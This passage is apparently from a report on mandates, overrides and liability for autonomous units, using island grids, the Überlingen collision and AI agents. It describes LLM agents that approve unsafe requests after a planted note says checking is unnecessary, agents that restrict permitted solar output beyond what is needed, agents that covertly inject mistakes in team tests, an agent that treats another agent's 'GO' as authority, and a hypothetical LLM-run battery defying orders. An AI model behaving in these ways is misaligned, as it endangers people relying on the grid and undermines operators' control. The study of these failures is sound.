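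The gate's effectiveness also depended on how it used the independent readings. Xia compared the direct check, without the trial step, with a method that fed the same meter readings into the software that estimates the state of the grid. When both were calibrated to the same rate of refusals, the direct check approved 8% of unsafe requests and the estimation method approved 32%. The estimator had averaged the correct readings with corrupted ones that outweighed them, much as the four batteries outweighed the one that had information about the hot cable.

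When Xia tailored the data corruption to each gate, the alternative gate at first approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia then made that gate predict an action's effect from the operator's own commands instead of the units' reports, and the figure fell to 20%. With the same change, the estimation method approved 78%. Ordinary mistakes in the grid's records also led to unsafe approvals. Each solar unit and customer meter connects to one of three wires, and when the records listed the wrong wire for a solar unit, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the alternative gate 12%. The extra meters helped less here because the gate used the same faulty records to interpret their readings.

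### Whether language-model agents check for themselves

Xia also tested language-model agents in November 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The agents could read the independent meters but didn't have to. When the data were corrupted, a simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request. The agents read the meters in at least 89% of runs, noticed the discrepancy, and caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests.

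This caution was easy to weaken. When Xia added a note that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. A gate outside the agents blocked all three approvals. Across all conditions, it prevented seven violations and caused none.

The agents' caution also reduced the grid's output. In safe cases with correct data, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra solar output requested, while the trusting program combined with the gate allowed 96%. For this task, a simple program with a good gate was more useful than a careful agent without one.

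In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. When the gate was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the gate was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the violations were actions that the gate had wrongly approved, so a better gate would have helped more than a stricter rule about using it.

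### Replacing what the unit supplied

Disconnecting a suspect unit can do more harm than leaving it connected. If battery 3 supplies 12 kilowatts instead of 20, disconnecting it increases the gap the other four have to fill from 8 to 20 kilowatts. But if the battery is charging at 10 kilowatts, disconnecting it reduces the gap from 30 to 20 kilowatts and prevents a power cut.

False alarms matter for the same reason. If the coordinator automatically disconnected any battery with a residual above 1.5 kilowatts, it would disconnect a healthy one about 12 times an hour. It is safer to start with an easily reversed step, such as taking another reading, and to disconnect a battery only on stronger evidence.

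When the coordinator disconnects battery 3, droop control covers the loss within seconds. The coordinator then calculates new setpoints for the remaining units, a step called redispatch. This returns frequency to target but leaves the island without headroom.

The coordinator needs a reserve, such as a 25-kilowatt diesel generator, to restore the headroom. Once the generator and the four batteries are each supplying 20 kilowatts, the island can again survive the loss of any one unit. The generator has to start before anything else fails. Until then, the coordinator could lower the risk by asking customers to postpone some of their electricity use.

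Redispatch works best when it is based on each unit's actual output. Suppose the coordinator hasn't detected that battery 3 has stopped, and it divides the missing 20 kilowatts among all five batteries. It raises each setpoint by 4 kilowatts, but only four batteries respond, so the island is still 4 kilowatts short. The next correction leaves it 0.8 kilowatts short. The error shrinks quickly here, but it can grow in a less stable system.

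In *A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control*, Ghai, Madhushani and colleagues (2022) disabled one controller of a simulated aircraft that had more control inputs than it needed. A standard learning method kept adjusting as if that controller were still following its policy, and it lost control of the aircraft in one of three kinds of disturbance. With their own method, the other controllers adapted to what each controller had actually done and kept the aircraft stable. The method requires every controller to see the others' actions and to have an accurate model of the aircraft.

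The suspect unit also needs a safe fallback mode, a simple behaviour it can maintain without the failed part. If the language model that chooses battery 3's output is at fault, the battery can return to a fixed setpoint of 20 kilowatts and its droop rule, and the island loses nothing. If the inverter itself is faulty, the battery has to disconnect. A robotaxi's fallback should get it out of the junction. A fallback that requires a message from the coordinator won't work when the link has failed.

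### Teams with a faulty member

Teams of software agents can also replace a faulty member's work if another agent has done the same job. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They had one agent in each team introduce mistakes without the others knowing. The teams wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and judged the quality of texts.

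Average scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent reviews the others' work. They fell by 10.5 points in flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 23.7 points in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer and could reject a bad one. If so, the duplicated work serves the same purpose as headroom on the island.

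The comparison is limited because it included only two teams of each kind, and one linear team and one flat team did only coding, the task in which a faulty agent caused the most damage. The coordinator was also never the faulty agent, so the tests can't show whether a hierarchy that copes well with a faulty sub-agent would cope badly with a faulty coordinator.

Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. One instructed every agent to challenge the work it received, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two teams that were more vulnerable. The inspector was also a language model, so it could make the same errors as the other agents.

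The evidence on newer models is less direct. Kim and colleagues' larger study also found that centralised teams failed less often than independent ones, but it measured ordinary mistakes. Xia's agents from November 2026 worked alone, so their results don't show which team structure copes best. The agents often checked suspicious data without being told to, and a team whose members all did that might depend less on a central reviewer.

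## Who may override whom, and who answers for the result

A protective device that acts independently of the coordinator can cause an accident if some units obey the device and others obey the coordinator. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed the air traffic controller, and the other had followed its cockpit warning system.

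### The Überlingen collision

In air traffic control, a controller on the ground acts as coordinator and keeps aircraft apart by assigning altitudes and headings. Large aircraft also carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, in case the controller fails. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains how it works. The TCAS units in nearby aircraft exchange radio signals and calculate when the aircraft will be closest. At high altitude, a unit gives a traffic advisory 48 seconds before that point, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units coordinate so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. The designers expected crews to respond within seconds, without asking the controller.

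Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet that night, on courses that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole area from two workstations while his colleague rested. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report of Germany's accident investigators, describes the other problems. Technicians had put the radar system into a fallback mode, which removed a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller didn't know it was missing. The main telephone lines were off and the backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who had noticed the danger couldn't get through. A delayed Airbus on another frequency took up much of the Zurich controller's attention.

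| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller orders the passenger jet, a Tupolev, to descend 1,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS gives "climb" to the Tupolev, which has begun to descend, and "descend" to the cargo plane, a Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
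| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing the crew to climb. According to the FAA's transcript, the reply was that the controller "is guiding us down", and the crew continued to descend. The copilot repeated his objection five seconds before the collision.

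The Boeing's captain, briefly alone at the controls, followed the TCAS advisory to descend. He couldn't tell the controller immediately because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. His crew reported the descent 23 seconds after the advisory, but the Airbus was calling at the same time. The controller had watched the Tupolev begin to descend, believed he had resolved the conflict, and turned back to the Airbus.

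### Two plans that would each have worked

The controller gave his order too late to keep the aircraft as far apart as the rules required, but the BFU concludes that the order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

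| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Stays level | The aircraft miss each other |
| Climbs, as TCAS instructed | Descends, as TCAS instructed | The aircraft miss each other |
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Descends, as TCAS instructed | Collision |

This is why a rule that both crews know can matter more than which authority the rule favours. Suppose, as a simplification, that either plan always works if both crews follow it, and that mixing the plans always causes a collision. If each crew independently has a 90% chance of following TCAS, the chance that both choose the same plan is:

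0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If everyone must follow the same authority and its plan fails one time in 20, the aircraft avoid each other 95% of the time. Requiring everyone to follow one slightly worse plan is safer than letting each of two competent crews choose between two perfect plans.

There are still good reasons to prefer TCAS in the last half-minute. It communicates directly with the other aircraft, while a controller has to wait for the radar display to update and for a gap in the radio traffic. The BFU calculates that the Zurich controller could not have seen the Boeing descending until 16 seconds after the advisory. TCAS also gives a resolution advisory only when the controller's separation has already failed or is about to, so the controller's order to the crew is then weaker evidence that the controller has the situation under control.

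### Why the crews followed different authorities

Both crews did what their airlines had trained them to do. The Boeing's operator based its manual on FAA guidance that gave TCAS resolution advisories priority over the controller's instructions. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean either a last defence that takes over when the main system fails or a secondary source that gives way to the main one.

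In this report's terms, the Boeing's descent was a departure its mandate authorised, while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the coordinator as its mandate required. Each mandate made sense by itself, but the two were incompatible. The BFU lists this incompatibility among the causes of the accident, describing the international rules, national rules and manuals as incomplete and partly contradictory. It also notes that the Tupolev's crew had no suitable simulator for practising TCAS responses, and that in making their decision they did not take into account that the other aircraft had probably received the opposite advisory.

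Written rules were only part of the problem, because an urgent instruction from someone who appears to see the whole situation is hard to ignore. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported after the accident that pilots from British, Danish and Russian airlines and the Royal Air Force thought they would probably have followed the controller too, even though they knew their procedures required the opposite.

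The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Tokyo confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines aircraft and ordered the wrong one, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, to descend. TCAS then instructed it to climb, but its crew continued to descend. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was also descending because its crew had followed TCAS. The pilots saw each other's aircraft and swerved, passing about 135 metres apart. The 747's sudden dive injured about 100 people.

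The order over Japan was a mistake, while the order over Überlingen was a workable response to what the controller knew. The same rule would have protected both pairs of aircraft, which helps because crews have no time to find out whether a controller is right. Japanese investigators called for such a rule in July 2002, but the Überlingen collision had already happened.

### The precedence rule

The BFU made the same recommendation in October 2002. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, adopted stronger rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November.

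UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British regulator's copy of the European rule, now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. (ACAS is the international name for systems such as TCAS.) Pilots must change their flight path no more than necessary and tell the controller as soon as their workload allows. When the conflict is over, they must promptly return to the controller's instructions and report that they are doing so.

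A pilot who can't safely climb may decline to climb, but the rule forbids manoeuvring in the opposite direction, with no exception for danger. The crew of the other aircraft can therefore rely on this aircraft not to descend into their path, even if it doesn't climb. A related provision, UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, leaves the pilot with the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision.

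Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others that its manoeuvre affects. Responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges that the aircraft has resumed its earlier clearance, or when the crew acknowledges a new one. The rule transfers authority and responsibility together, so controllers don't answer for manoeuvres they aren't allowed to change.

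The controller's responsibility ends when the aircraft leaves its assigned path, but his duty not to interfere begins only when he hears about the advisory. In between, he may give a contradictory order in good faith, as the Zurich controller did when he repeated his instruction. The BFU recommended sending advisories to controllers' screens automatically. Some countries have introduced this, but a rule that depends on the controller's knowledge would still fail whenever the message was late. The pilot therefore has to follow the advisory whether or not the controller knows about it.

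Engineers also changed TCAS to work better when a crew disobeys it. The FAA describes a version, published in 2008, that can reverse its instructions in more situations. If one aircraft keeps descending when it should climb, TCAS can instruct the other to climb instead. Engineers had proposed such a change before the Überlingen collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later found that the change would have prevented the accident if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed advisory.

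Some pilots have disobeyed advisories since then. In a near miss that Learmount describes, the pilot of a Boeing 767 followed a controller's instruction to climb when the advisory was to descend. An Airbus was climbing on its own advisory, and the two aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. Eurocontrol found in 2017 that pilots followed advisories inaccurately in about a quarter of cases. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warns that some crews have read their manuals as permission to ignore an advisory when they judge by sight that they are safe.

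Other pilots use the exception too freely. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety notice for aviation staff, describes crews that ignored the controller after only a traffic advisory, or after noticing another aircraft on the display. The controller's instruction still applies until TCAS gives a resolution advisory. According to the FAA, the traffic display isn't precise enough for planning a manoeuvre, and the other aircraft's crew would not know about the manoeuvre. A mandate to depart from orders therefore needs to make clear when it starts to apply, and that it takes priority once it does.

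### The American pilot's mandate

US law deals with the same problem in eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, which lets a pilot deviate from a clearance only after getting an amended one, in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory. A pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask immediately, and one who deviates because of an emergency or an advisory must notify the controller as soon as possible.

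eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The full text in CustomsMobile's *§ 91.3* adds that the pilot must send the regulator a written report if asked. An engine fire might justify an immediate descent through another aircraft's altitude, for example, but not a detour to a more convenient airport once the fire is out.

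The regulator added the wording about TCAS in 1995, after the airlines' trade association asked for a change on the grounds that TCAS was an advisory system and not an emergency one (Federal Register, 1995). All US commercial aircraft with more than 30 seats carried the system by 1990, but the rule on clearances still made an exception only for emergencies. For about five years, then, pilots had equipment that could instruct them to leave their assigned altitude and a rule that didn't mention it. An operator can create the same gap by adding a protective function to a battery or robot without updating its mandate.

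The American exception is also weaker than the European rule, because it permits pilots to follow TCAS but does not require them to. Permission is enough to protect a pilot from punishment, but it is less useful to the other crew, who need to know what that pilot will do. The FAA has tried to address this through training and guidance, including a 2008 notice to airlines titled "Fly the RA".

### The grid operator's mandate

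A comparable rule in North America, NERC's standard TOP-001, requires power station operators to carry out instructions from the control rooms responsible for the transmission network and for balancing supply and demand. Operators may refuse only if the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If they can't comply, they must tell the control room that gave the instruction.

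| Rule | Grounds for departing | What the unit may do | Notice | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flight rules | An emergency or a resolution advisory | In an emergency, only what it requires; otherwise, respond to the advisory | To the controller, as soon as possible | Written report on an emergency deviation, if the regulator asks |
| European TCAS rule | A resolution advisory | Follow it with the smallest possible change of path, then return | To the controller, as soon as workload allows and again on returning | None in this rule |
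| North American grid standard | The order is impossible or would breach a safety, equipment or legal requirement | Not carry out the order | To the control room that gave the order | Compliance audits |

The rules specify the grounds for departure in advance, limit the action to what those grounds justify, and require prompt notice. Someone outside the unit can usually review the departure later. None of the rules gives the unit a general right to act on its own view of what is best.

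The aviation rule and the grid standard differ in what they allow the unit to do instead. A pilot may take a new course of action, because an aircraft in danger can't just stop. The grid standard only excuses the operator from carrying out the order. If a power station's bearing is overheating, its operator may refuse to raise output, but may not then choose any output they like. The operator also may not refuse because they think the control room has misjudged the evening's demand. They have to raise that doubt by telephone and comply in the meantime.

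These rules can serve as a model for the island's batteries. In the earlier example, battery 3 had good reason to refuse an order to charge when frequency was already 0.06 hertz low, but its mandate didn't cover the case. The coordinator could add a clause:

- If frequency is more than 0.05 hertz below target, the battery may decline an order to charge.
- It must keep its previous setpoint and continue to follow the droop rule.
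- It must report the refusal immediately, with its frequency reading.
- It must carry out the order once frequency is within 0.02 hertz of target, unless the coordinator has withdrawn it.
- The coordinator must review every refusal the next day.

The coordinator would then know what a refusing battery will do and could plan for it. The other four batteries would not need to predict how battery 3's software would decide. If a bad frequency sensor caused the refusal, the reading in the report would help the coordinator find the fault.

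### Loads without a mandate

No comparable rule applied to the data centres that disconnected in Virginia in July 2026. The reliability standards applied to the companies that own and run power stations and transmission networks, not to customers such as data centres. Customers had always been free to switch off their equipment, and the grid could tolerate this because each customer was small and they rarely switched off together.

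Those disconnections are therefore hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised. In effect, the data centres had unlimited permission to stop taking power, with no duty to warn the control room or coordinate their reconnection.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid in the United States, issued an order on reliability standards for these "computational loads" on 16 July, six days before the disconnections. The order led to a filing deadline of 31 December 2026, and rules on riding through disturbances are expected in 2027. Until such rules take effect, grid companies must rely mainly on their connection agreements with individual customers.

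A useful rule would need all the parts of a pilot's mandate. It would have to state how deep and long a voltage dip must be before a data centre may disconnect, and whether several short dips add up, as they did on the counters in Virginia. The rule could limit how much load disconnects at once and require an automatic signal to the control room. It would also have to govern reconnection, since thousands of megawatts returning together would cause a new disturbance. Fault recorders, which some of the Spanish plants lacked, would make later review possible.

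Such a rule would burden data-centre owners, who would have to keep sensitive equipment connected during disturbances that they can now avoid. But the grid's other users already bear a burden when thousands of megawatts of demand suddenly disconnect. The rule would make owners take that burden into account and give their engineers a common setting to design for.

### Who paid and who was convicted

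Who had authority doesn't fully determine who is responsible. After the near miss over Japan, police investigated the trainee controller, his supervisor and the captain of the 747, but prosecutors charged only the two controllers. A court acquitted them in 2006, finding that the trainee could not have foreseen the accident. An appeal court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended sentences, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2010.

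In the Überlingen case, a Swiss court in 2007 convicted four managers at Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich control centre, and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and one a fine. BFU had found that management had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. The courts never judged the controller, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004.

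Skyguide paid compensation to victims' families. Germany had delegated control of that airspace to the Swiss, but a court in Konstanz ruled in 2006 that Germany was still legally responsible for Skyguide's actions and had to compensate the Russian airline. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court could decide the question. The ruling is therefore a weak precedent, but its principle is relevant to any coordinator that delegates work, because the coordinator may still be partly responsible for the result.

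### When the sub-agent is software

Suppose a language model runs battery 3 and charges it at 10 kilowatts against a clear order. The island loses part of its supply, and a shop's frozen stock spoils. The shopkeeper might blame the battery's operator, the integrator who connected the model to the battery, the developer who trained the model, or the coordinator's owner. The shopkeeper can't sue the model, because it has no money and no legal personality.

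The law of agency seems relevant here because it deals with people who act for someone else, called the principal. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead him to believe the principal wants. He has *apparent authority* when the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead an outsider to believe that he is authorised, even if he is not. Suppose a company privately tells its buyer to spend no more than 10,000 euros but introduces her to suppliers as its head of purchasing. If she orders goods for 15,000, she exceeds her actual authority, but the company may still have to pay because the supplier reasonably relied on her position.

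Apparent authority has to come from the principal, so an agent can't create it by claiming to have it. In the Hugging Face incident, one software agent treated a second agent's message, "GO", as permission to continue. By the standard that applies to people, the message gave the first agent no authority, because neither OpenAI nor the user had done anything to suggest that the second agent could grant permission.

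But a program is not an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent must be a person, or an organisation that the law treats as one, and must consent to act for the principal. Agents owe duties of loyalty and obedience, and a court can order them to pay damages for breaking them. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other malfunctioning tool.

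This makes it harder for an owner to escape responsibility by showing that the software exceeded its mandate. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm that an employee caused while pursuing purely private business, but the law doesn't recognize software as having any private business. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The case was a small claim about words rather than machinery, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to software that controls a battery.

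The operator's mandate for the software is still important evidence of whether the operator took reasonable care, and it can help the operator recover money from a developer or integrator whose product didn't work as promised.

### Delegation from one software agent to another

The evidence is harder to follow when one software agent gives work to another. Suppose battery 3's owner allows its software to vary the output by up to 5 kilowatts. The software asks a trading agent to find a buyer for some of the energy, and the trading agent asks a third agent to schedule the delivery. The third agent then changes the output by 10 kilowatts. Each agent may have acted on a request that looked valid, even though the owner never approved a change that large.

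A signed digital credential can prevent this if it travels with the request. It would state whose authority the agent is using, which equipment it may control, the 5-kilowatt limit and when the permission expires. Each agent could pass on the same permission or a narrower one, but not a wider one. A runtime gate at the battery would check the whole chain of permissions before releasing a command, and the owner could cancel the permission at any point.

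The credential can prove that the owner permitted a change of up to 5 kilowatts, but not that a particular 4-kilowatt change was sensible. It works best for numerical limits, because an agent would still have to interpret a signed permission to act "if the grid needs help".

### Rules for autonomous machines

European law is beginning to include mandates of this kind. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from January 2027 and covers machines with moving parts, such as warehouse robots. If a machine's behaviour can evolve and it works with some autonomy, its control system must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must also make it possible to correct the machine at any time. This makes the manufacturer responsible for setting and enforcing the machine's limits before anyone operates it.

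The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. When the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Companies that use the systems will have to monitor the results and assign competent people to oversee them. An integrator that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become subject to the provider's duties.

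These requirements fit some physical systems better than others. A person can stop a robot that is about to enter the wrong aisle, but can't review each response of a battery during a two-second fall in frequency. People have to oversee such fast actions by setting limits beforehand and examining the records afterwards. A stop button also needs a safe state for the system to fall back to. Battery 3's scheduling software may not count as a safety component, even though its mistakes can affect the whole island.

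Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, require human approval at important points, and make particular people accountable. This helps an operator organise its work, but it doesn't establish whom someone harmed by an agent can sue.

### Should the operator pay for everything?

Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm even if nobody can show that it was careless. The main argument for this is that the operator decides to use the system, benefits from it, and can usually reduce the risk most directly. Strict liability also gives the victim one obvious party to claim from, so the victim doesn't have to obtain a developer's training records or work out which of several companies caused the loss.

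A numerical example shows how sharing liability can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the battery has a 10% chance each year of causing a 50,000-euro loss. A runtime gate costs 2,000 euros a year and reduces the chance to 2%. It therefore prevents an average loss of:

(0.10 − 0.02) × 50,000 = 4,000 euros a year

An operator that has to pay the full loss will buy the gate. If the law always splits the loss equally among four companies, the gate saves the operator only 1,000 euros a year, so the operator won't buy it. Under international treaties on nuclear power, by contrast, all claims generally go to the plant's operator.

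The argument for shared liability is that the operator can't make every improvement. Suppose 1,000 batteries use the same model, and the developer could halve each one's 10% risk by spending 100,000 euros on better training. This would prevent an average of 2.5 million euros in losses a year. No operator can retrain the model, and a small one may have little power to make the developer do it. If operators pay for all the losses, the developer has too little reason to act. The law also has to allow for a shared fault that affects hundreds of batteries on one evening, which may bankrupt their owners and leave the victims unpaid.

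Product liability law already puts some of this responsibility on developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Manufacturers and the makers of defective components can be liable for a defect even if they weren't careless. But the directive protects individuals and excludes damage to property used only for business, so it would not help the shopkeeper with the frozen stock.

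The two approaches are compatible if the law separates the victim's claim from the later division of the cost. For example, under the Montreal Convention on international air travel, an airline must compensate an injured passenger up to a fixed limit without proof of fault, and it can then seek repayment from others who contributed to the accident. For battery 3, the operator would pay the shopkeeper first and then recover the money from whichever company had failed to do its part.

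| What the records show | Who should bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|
| The operator removed or bypassed the gate | The operator |
| The integrator gave the model a way around the gate | The integrator |
| The model failed in a way that the developer had promised to prevent | The developer |
| The coordinator sent a wrong or ambiguous order, and the battery followed its mandate | The owner of the coordinator |

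This arrangement protects victims better than an equal split does. The operator still has a reason to buy the gate, and the developer is still liable for its own mistakes. The arrangement requires compulsory insurance, so that the operator can pay, and reliable logs of the orders, the readings and the software's actions. Without those logs, the operator would have trouble proving that another company was at fault and would usually bear the whole loss.

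Investigators will sometimes find from the records that every company followed its own instructions but that the instructions were incompatible. After the Überlingen collision, the BFU addressed its recommendations to the international aviation agency and to regulators in Switzerland, Russia and the United States, because no airline or control centre could have made the rules consistent alone. In such cases, the operator's insurance can compensate the victims, but only the bodies that write the rules can change them to prevent another accident.
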